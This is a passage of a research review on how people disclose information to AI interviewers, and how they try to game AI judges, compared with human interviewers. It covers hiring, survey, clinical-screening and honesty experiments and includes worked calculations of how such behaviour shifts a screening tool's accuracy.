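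Most of the 22 people who chatted with Sam suspected that Sam, like D12, was a chatbot, but they still wrote more to Sam than to D12. Laban takes this to mean that a human name and introduction can change behaviour without changing belief. That may be right, but every participant met both partners and could see what the researchers were comparing. Dolan mentions that some may have behaved as they thought the researchers expected.

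For today's chatbots the opposite problem may be more common, because users can tell they are talking to an AI without a label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasion experiment with 1,500 people, compared chats with and without an AI label and found no difference in the length of the opening message. But 98% of the people who saw no label also said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and about 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

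This result suggests that adding a notice to an obvious chatbot changes little. It doesn't show that people write to an AI as they would to a person, since almost nobody in the experiment thought they were writing to a person. It is therefore no reason to trust an evaluation built on human conversations. The people in those conversations believed they were talking to a person, and removing the notice from the chatbot wouldn't restore that belief.

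### The average over earlier studies

To look beyond single experiments, Zhou and colleagues searched four databases in February 2024 for peer-reviewed studies in which healthy adults dealt one-to-one with a machine in some conditions and a human in others. The partner had to play the same role and perform equally well in both, although voice and appearance could differ. They found 162 studies, sorted people's responses into 23 types, and averaged the effects for each type separately. The averages used 468 effect sizes from the 146 studies with enough data, which were published between 2003 and 2024.

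The table gives the results that matter most for evaluations. A negative number means that people showed less of the response with a machine, or rated the machine lower. The range is the 95% confidence interval for the average, and a narrower range means a more precise estimate.

| Response | Average effect | Range | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting on purpose | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
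| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Behaving morally | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
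| Acting on trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Adapting to the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Performing the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

On average, people disclosed about as much to machines as to humans. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the results were about 11 times more likely if there was no average effect than if there was one, which is evidence against an average difference.

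If people tell a machine more about their drinking and less about their headaches, a review that pools both kinds of study can find an average effect of zero even though both effects are real. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the disclosure results varied more than chance would explain. The test was not significant (p = 0.11), so they did not look for circumstances that raise or lower disclosure. But with only nine studies, such a test can easily miss real variation, and they estimated that 45% of the variation came from real differences between studies.

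The review also covers older technology. Most of the machines followed rules, used older machine-learning methods or had a hidden human operator, and no study of generative AI met the criteria. Most participants had a single session in a laboratory or online. The Würzburg, Kleinert, Alsaad and Warren-Smith experiments appeared after the review's search and used text. Their results all lean toward people writing less to an AI or being less willing to confide in it. For a text chatbot in 2026, these experiments probably deserve more weight than the review's average, although there are only four of them and they used different measures.

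### What could explain the disagreement

Much of the conflict disappears if comfort and information are separate, because people may feel less nervous with a machine and still tell it less. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which they felt less tension with a robot. Lucas's team measured something close to comfort, while the Würzburg researchers measured how much useful information people gave. The 22 people who chatted with D12 and Sam wrote less to D12 than to Sam, but with more feeling.

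Fear of judgement should matter most for facts that people are ashamed of. Few people are ashamed of having the flu, so a listener that doesn't judge should make little difference there. But a good flu report takes effort, because the writer has to remember when the illness started, how high the fever was and what makes the symptoms worse. People have less reason to make that effort if they doubt that the reader can use the details. Kunde suggests that many people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case, a belief that psychologists call uniqueness neglect. The University of Würzburg presents this as a likely reason for the shorter reports, along with doubts about the AI's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. Kleinert and colleagues also attribute their students' shorter replies to lower motivation.

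If both accounts are right, people should disclose more embarrassing facts and less ordinary detail when the listener is called an AI. A direct test would have to vary both the label and how embarrassing the subject is, and none of the experiments described here varied both.

The imagined consultation doesn't fit this explanation well. Few questions carry more stigma than whether someone hears voices, yet people showed no preference for the chatbot. They might have preferred it if they had really had to answer. But people also tell doctors shameful things because a doctor can do something about them. Alsaad and colleagues argue that AI systems seem to lack accountability and a sense of responsibility for the patient, which could outweigh any relief at not being judged. On this view, a survey about drug use differs from a medical consultation because the survey respondent wants nothing in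 return.

Privacy concerns could make people disclose more or less to an AI, depending on whom they worry about. The word "AI" may reassure a patient that no nurse is judging them, but it may also suggest that a company is storing every word. Lucas's participants heard in both conditions that the system would preserve their anonymity. A patient who logs in to a clinic's chatbot under their own name has no such assurance. But respondents to the sealed-envelope surveys were more honest even though they knew that someone would read their answers later. A clinic might therefore keep part of the benefit even if its patients know that a doctor will see the interview the next day.

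These effects may also change as people get used to the system, which a single session can't reveal. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients who dealt repeatedly with an animated character gave more flattering answers about themselves over time, while those who used a text system gave less flattering ones.

### What the effects would do to the clinic's score

An effect size is easier to relate to a decision when it is roughly converted into a change in the share of heavy drinkers who mention their drinking. Suppose that heavy drinkers' willingness to talk about their drinking follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point mentions it. With the nurse, 70% are above that point. If the AI label raises or lowers everyone's willingness by a given effect size, we can calculate the new share from the curve. The tool still catches 90% of those who mention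 drinking and 10% of those who don't.

| Assumed effect on disclosure | Mention drinking | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| +0.39, if disclosure rises as much as fear fell in Lucas's experiment | 82% | 75.6% |
| +0.21, the top of the range in Zhou and colleagues | 77% | 71.5% |
| No effect | 70% | 66% |
| −0.16, the bottom of that range | 64% | 61.4% |
| −0.22, the gap between the phone chats in Alsaad and colleagues | 62% | 59.6% |

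The clinic requires the tool to catch at least 60% of heavy drinkers. A gap as small as the one between the two phone chats, which was not statistically significant, would make the tool fail. The whole range from Zhou and colleagues stays above 60%, but it describes the average of nine studies, and a particular clinic could easily fall outside it. The top row is the most speculative because it treats a drop in fear as a rise in disclosure. None of these experiments checked people's statements against a record such as a blood test, so they can't show whether people who say more are also telling more of the truth.

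The table also assumes that the tool does as well as before on each mention of drinking, which may not hold because messages were shorter in the newer experiments. If patients mentioned their drinking to an AI more often but in fewer words, the tool could do worse on each mention, and this could cancel most of the gain in the top rows, as in the earlier example.

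## Predicting disclosure: interviews that an AI conducts

A clinic that installs an AI interviewer changes more than the interviewer's label. The AI words its own follow-up questions, sometimes mishears, and may continue where a nurse would stop. Some patients will refuse to talk to it, and if the clinic lets patients choose, the AI and the nurse will interview different kinds of patients. Studies of working AI interviewers can't separate these influences the way the label experiments did. That matters less for a forecast, because the clinic will get all of them at once.

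The meaning of "telling more" does matter. A patient can use more words, reveal more private facts, or give more accurate answers, and none guarantees the others. "I like a beer with the football, my father was just the same" is longer than "a bottle of vodka a day" but reveals much less, and either could be false. The clinic's tool depends mostly on private facts, since it does well when patients mention their drinking. The clinic itself wants accurate answers, but word counts are the easiest of the three to collect.

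### Seventy thousand job applications

The largest of these studies comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of these, 40,103 were randomly assigned to a phone interview with an AI, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group in which the applicant could choose between the two.

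The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the decision. The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work and past jobs. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results and decided whether to make an offer. The AI only gathered information, much as it would in the clinic, where a separate tool evaluates that information.

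| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| still had it a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

That is about ten extra offers per thousand applicants, and all three gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the company's recruiters to guess the result, only 15% predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% predicted fewer.

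The employment records suggest that the AI did not simply make weak applicants look good. Of the 1,179 offers that followed human interviews, 626 (53%) led to someone who was still in the job a month later, compared with 2,172 (56%) of the 3,904 offers that followed AI interviews. If recruiters had been giving the extra offers to unsuitable people, that share should have fallen. Jabarian makes a similar argument in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, and in a revised version of the paper Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the hired workers were no less productive. Still, staying a month in a call centre is a weak test of suitability, and people leave such jobs for reasons that no interview would reveal, like a better offer or a sick child.

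### Refusals, breakdowns and choices

In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant objected to talking to an AI and didn't want to go on. In another 7%, the system broke down. Records of human interviews contain no such cases, so an evaluation built on those records leaves them out.

They could decide the matter for the clinic. Its tool catches 66% of heavy drinkers from the nurse's interviews, and the clinic requires 60%. If 5% of heavy drinkers refuse the AI and the tool does as well as ever on the rest, it catches 62.7%. If the system also fails for 7%, it catches 58%, and the clinic has missed its target without a single patient becoming more secretive. (Sending those patients to the nurse would fix this, if somebody remembers to do it.)

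People answering a survey have less reason to stay on the line than job applicants do. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) tried out an AI interviewer on 104 members of a US survey panel. The researchers work either for VKL Research, which makes the system, or for the survey company SSRS. In the April 2025 round, 70 people picked up. The system introduced itself as an AI and gave them the chance to stop, and 29 hung up during this introduction. Of the 41 who answered at least one question, 30 finished.

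In an earlier round in March, only 32% of those who started the interview finished it, compared with 73% in April. The March system stuttered, lagged, and sometimes fell silent while the other person was waiting for it to speak. Leybzon and colleagues fixed these faults, but they also gave some people a shorter questionnaire in April. Among those who got the long version, 57% finished. The questions and the days of the week had changed too, so the repairs may explain only part of the improvement. No human interviewer made the same calls, so nobody knows how many of the 29 would have hung up on a person.

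In the hiring experiment, 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI, but this is better evidence that people will put up with an AI for convenience than that they feel freer with one. The AI could start right away, whereas a recruiter had to find a slot. The question also wasn't neutral for applicants who were slow to choose, because the AI itself called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

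The people who picked the AI also scored lower than those who picked a human, both in language (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and in reasoning (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). If a clinic let patients choose between an AI and a nurse, and then compared what patients told each, the result would partly reflect differences between the two groups of patients. The choice itself can also be informative. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built on the same experiment, in which an employer who draws inferences from applicants' choices hires more accurately but leaves weaker applicants worse off.

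### What the applicants said

Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts for 34,109 applications. The AI's interviews covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters' covered 5.5. An interview counted as comprehensive if it opened and closed naturally and covered at least eight topics. About 42% of the AI's interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'.

This may partly reflect how the interviewers behaved, rather than applicants opening up to the AI. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. An interview that isn't cut short will cover more topics, regardless of how open the applicant is. Applicants were also unresponsive or distracted more often with the AI, in 12% of its interviews compared with 7% of the recruiters'.

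If we count an offer as a success, the formula for input shift gives a rough estimate of how much the extra comprehensive interviews could explain. Among the recruiters' own interviews, comprehensive ones led to an offer about 34 percentage points more often than the rest. Three more comprehensive interviews per hundred would raise the offer rate by about one point, which is the entire gain. But recruiters also cut interviews short when they have already decided against someone, so part of the 34-point gap reflects the applicant rather than the interview. When Jabarian and Henkel adjust for test scores, the recruiter and several other factors, the gap shrinks to 9.5 points and the predicted gain to 0.3 points. By that estimate, the mix of interviews explains less than a third of the extra offers.

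The applicants' way of talking changed as well. In the recruiters' interviews, offers went more often to people who had more back-and-forth with the interviewer, a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. They went less often to people who asked a lot of questions or kept saying things like "uh-huh". The AI's interviews had more back-and-forth, fewer questions and fewer uh-huhs, and Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI brings out more of what recruiters reward. (It isn't better at everything: according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, Jabarian finds humans slightly better at drawing out complex sentences.)

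This should worry owners of screening tools trained on human interviews. People say "uh-huh" to show a speaker that they are following, and they have little reason to do so with a machine. Someone who never says it to an AI may be very different from someone who never says it to a recruiter, yet the tool would give both the same credit. That would be a conditional shift, and testing the tool on more human interviews wouldn't reveal it. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn more generally that better results on a company's private records are evidence about the task tested and don't prove that hiring has improved.

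### Whether a score of 2 meant the same thing

Recruiters scored each interview from 1 to 3. The AI's interviews averaged 2.01, and the recruiters' own averaged 1.90. The whole difference came from recruiters giving the AI's interviews more 2s and fewer 1s, since 3s were about as common in both groups.

I would not take this to mean that applicants did better with the AI, and neither should the owner of an evaluation.

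Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview. They rated their own interviewees just after talking to them, but rated the AI's interviewees from a recording and a transcript, without having met them. The comparison covers only people who applied in person at one of the company's offices, because recruiters did not have to log scores for the others. At the offices, recruiters met applicants face to face, while the AI spoke to them by phone. The higher scores could therefore come from better information, more lenient scoring, or recruiters not having seen how the applicant behaved in person.

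The written test was the same for everybody. Applicants interviewed by the AI scored slightly lower in language (3.15 against 3.24) and about the same in reasoning. This check is imperfect because people who dropped out after the interview never took the test.

Recruiters also used the scores differently. After recruiters' own interviews, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher (the typical spread among applicants) had a 9-percentage-point higher chance of an offer. After the AI's interviews, the difference was only about 4 points, and the language test counted for more. With adjustments for the recruiter, the job and other factors, the drop is smaller, from 10 points to 7. Perhaps recruiters trusted the AI's interviews less. Or perhaps a recruiter who has met an applicant forms an impression that affects both the score and the decision, so the two match more closely. Either way,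 a hiring rule based on scores from human interviews would not carry over unchanged to AI interviews.

Job starts and retention are safer to compare because they come from employment records. Another option is to use blinded judges, as in two hiring experiments described in *Better Together*.

*Better Together* (2025) explains that, in one of two experiments, every candidate did an AI interview but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. In the other, only some candidates were invited to the AI interview. The hiring managers who later met the candidates never saw the reports and did not know who was in which group, so their judgements were comparable between groups. A clinic could blind its raters in a similar way by asking doctors to rate transcripts with the interviewer's lines removed.

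### Longer answers

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), from Ohio State University and elsewhere, studied what an AI's follow-up questions add. They asked 2,243 Americans for their views on tariffs and on letting undocumented immigrants stay. Some people only ticked an answer. Others ticked an answer and then typed a reply to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" In the remaining groups, an AI asked follow-up questions based on what the person had written. Its instructions allowed up to three, but it sometimes asked more.

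People wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs when the AI interviewed them than when they answered the fixed question, which more than doubled the length of their answers. They also gave about 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, so the extra words were not all padding. But the experiment had no human interviewer, and a person who asked three follow-up questions might have got answers just as full.

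The follow-up questions also affected people's opinions. Austin and colleagues repeated the tick-box questions later in the survey. People who had talked to the AI after ticking an answer were more likely to change it than people who had only ticked one, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. The fixed question had a smaller effect, 6 points on immigration and 3 on tariffs. On average, the AI's respondents moved towards the extremes by only about a twentieth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the estimates for the fixed question were similar but less certain. Having to explain oneself may cause these changes, whoever is asking. When the AI interview came before the tick-box question, support for letting immigrants stay was about a third of a point higher, but views on tariffs did not change.

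This is a reason to be careful about which measure an evaluation uses to check what patients tell the AI. If the clinic had patients fill in a drinking questionnaire after the AI interview, the interview could change their answers. It would not affect a blood sample taken the same day.

Answers can also lose depth without getting shorter. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice AI interview 15 students about their use of AI tools, and a researcher then asked them how it had gone. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. But some put in less effort. One student said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers". The typical answer was 18.4 words long with the AI and 18.6 with the researcher, so a word count would not have shown the drop in effort, although the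 two conversations covered different topics.

The AI's questioning was partly to blame. It asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns. It had been instructed to ask one question at a time, but more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question contained several, and students often answered the first and forgot the rest. If a clinic's AI asks "How much do you drink, and has anyone ever worried about it?", patients may answer only the first question.

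### More private facts

An AI interviewer can also collect private facts that nobody needs. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) studied this oversharing with 188 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a slightly awkward subject because some people hide it. Afterwards, 66 participants submitted their transcripts unchanged, 62 could edit theirs freely, and 60 could edit theirs with the help of a tool.

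The tool uses a language model to find and underline details that might identify the participant, such as names, employers, places and dates. For each one, the participant can replace it with a placeholder, choose a vaguer wording (the name of a school district becomes "local school district"), or leave it unchanged. Participants using the tool removed 41.2% of the identifying details. With free editing, the number of identifying details rose by 2.6%, because some people added to their answers.

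Removing the details did not measurably reduce the quality of the answers. Li and colleagues had a language model rate each answer for relevance, clarity and specificity, for a total score from 0 to 8. The average was 4.95 with the tool, 5.24 with free editing and 4.92 with no editing, and none of the differences was significant. The edited answers might still be less useful to an evaluator who needs exact details. For example, "recently" is a poor substitute if a tool uses the date of a patient's last drink. In three messages from the free-editing group, people changed their answers altogether.

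Li and colleagues conclude that people share more with a chatbot than they would if they were fully aware of the risk. That seems plausible, but accepting a suggestion takes one click, and some people may have accepted just because the tool made the suggestion. The chatbot had also asked about education and current jobs, so many of the details were answers to its questions. The experiment can't show that people tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person, because no human conducted any of the interviews.

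Identifying details aren't the same as shameful ones. Many people who would happily name their employer to a stranger would rather not discuss their drinking. The telephone pilots included questions on personal finances, crime and violence. A few days later, human interviewers called people back and asked how they had felt about discussing such things with an AI. Most said they had been at least as comfortable as they would have been with a person. In April, six people said they had been more comfortable, but only 24 took part in that follow-up, and none of them had hung up during the introduction. In the hiring experiment, where many more people answered a survey, applicants found the AI and the recruiters about equally stressful and equally comfortable to talk to, but they reported gender discrimination about half as often after an AI interview (3.3% against 6.0%).

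### More accurate answers

Comfort and openness are of little use if people answer less truthfully. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. Making an AI interviewer more conversational can apparently bring back some of the impression management that using a machine was supposed to remove.

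Other errors have nothing to do with honesty. Tirumala and colleagues cite evidence that people round numbers more when they speak than when they type, which matters for questions such as how many drinks they had last week. Speech recognition also adds mistakes. The best systems get about 5% of English words wrong, but about 11% when they transcribe live, as an interviewer must. Leybzon and colleagues found that their system sometimes recorded an answer of "liberal" as "somewhat liberal" without asking what the person meant. They also noticed a couple of people giving the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them, and suspect this is easier when no human is on the line.

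None of these studies checked what people told an AI or a human against an independent record of the truth. The hiring experiment comes closest, but its employment records show whether the people recruiters picked stayed in the job, not whether applicants were truthful when they said, for example, that they were happy to work night shifts.

For the clinic, such a comparison would mean randomly assigning patients to the nurse or the AI, giving everyone a blood test, and calculating what share of heavy drinkers and what share of other patients report heavy drinking to each interviewer. The second rate matters because some patients exaggerate their drinking to get help. Suppose the nurse and the AI each interview 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are heavy drinkers. If 70% of the heavy drinkers and 10% of the other 800 report heavy drinking to the nurse, she receives 220 reports, of which 140 are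 true. If the rates for the AI are 80% and 20%, it receives 320 reports, of which 160 are true. The AI therefore collects 100 more reports than the nurse, but 80 of them are false.

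## Predicting gaming: how people act when a machine judges them or plays against them

Unlike most participants in the disclosure experiments, job applicants, people who haggle with a company's chatbot, and patients who exaggerate their drinking to get help all have something to gain from what they say. People with something to gain try to work out what the other side rewards, and they may expect a machine to reward different things than a person would.

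People can respond in several ways. An applicant who is both methodical and imaginative may talk only about being methodical, which is selective but true. An applicant who has never used a spreadsheet may lie and claim years of experience. A customer may open with a lower offer to a chatbot than to a salesperson, which is a strategic move rather than a true or false claim. A fact-check would catch only the lie, but all three are gaming if people do them to get a better result from the system.

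### Sounding more analytical

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies of how applicants present themselves to an AI, with 13,342 participants in total. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task, which the researchers deliberately left unspecified. Those who expected the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person.

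The proposed explanation is that people believe an AI gives much more weight to logic and data than to feelings or hunches. Participants did believe this, rating the AI 5.79 out of 7 and the person 4.19 on how far the assessor valued analytical attributes over intuitive ones. Goergen and colleagues then tried to change the belief to find out whether it causes the behaviour.

Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the best performers won a place in a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if a participant puts them all at the top, 26 if they are all at the bottom, and 18 for an even mixture. In an experiment with 2,321 people, the median was 18 for those who expected an algorithm to judge them and 20 for those who expected a person. The median was also 20 for a third group, who expected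 the algorithm but first had to write down why they might be wrong about what it was good at.

A further experiment used a blunter instruction, telling participants that it is a misjudgment to think algorithms can't handle emotion and asking them for a reason why the algorithm might also focus on emotions and intuitions. These participants presented themselves as even less analytical than those who expected a human judge (a median of 21 against 20).

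This is good evidence that beliefs about the judge matter, but they may not be the whole explanation. In a pretest, the gentler exercise closed only about half of the gap between what people believed about the algorithm and what they believed about the person, yet in the main experiment it closed the whole gap in self-presentation. Writing about an algorithm's unexpected talents may also have given people a hint about what to say. In either case, a few sentences of instructions changed the answers.

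The effects are small for each person but can matter when there is a cut-off. In another study, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some of them had an AI judge one time and a human judge the other. Those people averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. Goergen and colleagues calculated that, with a hypothetical employer who accepts only candidates above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

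That figure probably overstates the AI's effect. People rarely answer the same questions identically twice, so some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same judge both times. Others may have crossed it in the opposite direction, and they are not subtracted from the 27%. The cut-off of 6 is also close to the average, so small changes move many people across it, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Nobody did the job, so the simulation can't show whether the employer would have hired worse people.

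The same study included people who described themselves without any assessment, and they averaged 5.42. In that first round, people averaged 5.60 for a human judge and 5.85 for an AI. If the unassessed answers are closest to the truth, applicants exaggerate for recruiters too, and a tool built on human interviews already accounts for some exaggeration. With an AI judge, the exaggeration would be more than twice as large.

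Evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event-planning job twice on a freelancing site. The 278 applicants described themselves as slightly more analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor (4.41 against 4.02), but the site did not allow proper random assignment. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had just completed a recruitment company's online games. The more these applicants suspected that an algorithm was judging them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, though the correlation was only 0.12. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), the company's software doesn't use AI. Applicants can therefore adjust their behaviour for an AI even when none is assessing them, and recent records of human hiring may already contain some of this behaviour.

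Adding a human to the process reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. When people read that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision, their median rank total was 19, compared with 18 for the AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment were told much the same thing, so they may also have changed their behavior a little.

### Work written for an AI grader

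Applicants can also let a chatbot write their answers, so that one AI produces the text and another judges it. The closest experiment concerns paid work instead of interviews. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 pictures each, plus a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. Half of them learned that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the other half that a graduate student would.

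Workers pasted text into 20.1% of the captions they wrote for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those they wrote for the student. Pasting is only a rough sign of outside help, since people can paste their own notes or retype what a chatbot wrote. The gap also depends on few people. Twenty-six workers pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and account for roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. The groups differ by about 200 pasted captions, which ten or eleven such workers could produce alone. I would treat the doubling as a plausible warning, not a reliable estimate.

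Almog and colleagues had both ChatGPT and graduate students grade every caption. Captions written for ChatGPT got lower marks from ChatGPT than captions written for a human (6.05 against 6.32 out of 9), but slightly higher marks from the students (5.07 against 4.97). Length explains much of this disagreement. People wrote longer captions for ChatGPT (251 characters against 229), and the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students preferred the ones written for a human.

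Outside help doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions with pasted text tended to get better marks. The workers may have cared less. Those with a human grader said a high score made them happier, regardless of the money (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). The change in behaviour raised the score under one grader and lowered it under the other, so a developer who looked at only one set of marks could be wrong about whether the work had got better or worse.

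### Lying to a machine

The best-known evidence on lying predates today's chatbots. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) ran two experiments in which 848 people tossed coins and could earn money by misreporting the results. Researchers can't tell from such a task whether any one person lied, but they can attribute reported wins beyond the number expected by chance to cheating. Participants cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person, whether or not the machine had human features.

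In the second experiment, Cohn and colleagues found that dishonest people preferred to deal with the machine when they could cheat. If an employer lets applicants choose their interviewer, a disproportionate share of the dishonest ones may therefore choose the AI.

Nobody could expose a lie in those experiments, but a clinic can order a blood test and an employer can call a former boss. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added a check. Each of 170 participants privately drew a number from 1 to 6, reported it, and earned more for reporting a higher number. Either a person or a machine then checked the report, with a heavy penalty for lying. Only some participants knew how the check worked. Nearly everyone drew a 2, so the researchers could see who lied and by how much.

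| Who checked | Participants | Honest | Exaggerated | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person, secret rules | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine, secret rules | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Whether a machine or a person did the checking made no difference when people knew the rules. Among people who did not know them, nearly half of those checked by the machine claimed the maximum, compared with about a fifth of those checked by a person. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the clearest change was in the size of the lies. But that result is based on only 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other (p = 0.044).

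Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person feels wrong, while a false report to an opaque machine feels more like a bet. If so, once people know the rules, both situations become a calculation of risk and reward, and the difference disappears. The machine in this experiment was an ordinary algorithm, so the result may not carry over to a language model that talks. They cite a 2024 study by Biener and Waeber in which people were more honest with a human than with a chatbot, but that study had no check.

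Disclosing the rules doesn't always help, however. Klesse, one of Goergen's co-authors, advises employers to disclose the criteria their AI uses, according to Rotterdam School of Management. That could correct applicants' false beliefs, and an employer discourages lying by explaining how it verifies employment histories. But if it explains which phrases earn points and can't verify them, it is telling applicants what to say.

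### How a cue loses its value

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people change what an algorithm sees in order to get a better decision. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, cite a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues on how to design algorithms when people can pay a cost to alter their own features. The basic rule is that a person alters a feature when the expected gain exceeds the cost. If x is how someone would normally answer and x′ is a rehearsed answer, they will switch when

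g × [P(x′) − P(x)] > c(x, x′)

g is what a favourable decision is worth to them, P is their estimate of the chance of getting it with each answer, and c is what they lose by switching, in money, time or discomfort.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that requires methodical work, and 400 of them are suited to it. A screening tool passes everyone who describes working step by step. In interviews with recruiters, 80% of the suited applicants talk that way, and so do 20% of the others. The tool passes 320 suited and 120 unsuited people, so 73% of those it passes are suited. It classifies 80% of all applicants correctly.

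Suppose the job is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and applicants think that talking about steps would improve their chances by 5 percentage points with a recruiter and 30 with an AI. The expected gain is then $50 with a recruiter and $300 with an AI. For people who don't naturally talk that way, the cost of preparing such answers, in time and trouble, is spread evenly between $100 and $500. None of them would prepare for a recruiter, but the half whose cost is below $300 would prepare for an AI.

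| Interviewer | Suited, passed | Unsuited, passed | Share of passes who are suited | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 320 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 73% | 80% |
| AI | 360 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 50% | 60% |

The applicants are just as suited to the job as before, and the tool still recognises talk about steps well, but that talk is now a weaker sign of who can do the work.

Reweighting the old test results would not reveal the problem. With the AI, 72% of applicants talk about steps, compared with 44% before. Applying the old success rates to this new mix would predict 76% accuracy, but the true figure is 60%. Input shift accounts for only about 4 of the 20 lost points. The other 16 come from conditional shift, because people who sound methodical to an AI are less often methodical than people who sound that way to a recruiter. The employer would need to know how some of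 the AI's interviewees perform to discover this.

The result depends on who can easily change their answers. If suited applicants could easily produce the right answers and the others couldn't produce them at all, all 400 suited people would pass along with the 120 unsuited people who already did, and the suited share of those passing would rise to 77%. A practical test works somewhat like this, since people who can do a task find it much easier to demonstrate than people who can't. Treiman and colleagues also mention research on groups that differ in how hard it is for them to change their answers. If only some applicants can afford coaching, the tool may end up favoring wealthier applicants.

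Chatbots make written answers much easier to change. If preparation cost everyone less than $50 in the example, all 1,000 applicants would talk about steps even to a recruiter, and the cue would be useless. An evaluation based on written applications from before chatbots can therefore go out of date even if a human still reads the new ones.

The theory usually assumes that people know what the algorithm rewards and respond optimally, which Treiman and colleagues consider unrealistic. Goergen's applicants acted on a guess about what machines in general reward. A tool that rewards warmth would get colder answers from people trying to score well, which would lower their scores. The evaluator therefore needs to find out both what the system rewards and what users think it rewards.

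### Playing against a machine

Negotiation, auctions and pricing differ from interviews because the best move depends on what the other side will do. Economists study such situations with simple games played for money. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used a guessing game in which three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two-thirds of the average of the three numbers wins.

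The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and choosing a higher number makes no sense. If everyone realises this, the target can't exceed 44, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30. Anyone who keeps reasoning this way arrives at 0. Most people stop after a step or two, so you can partly tell from a player's number how clever they think their opponents are.

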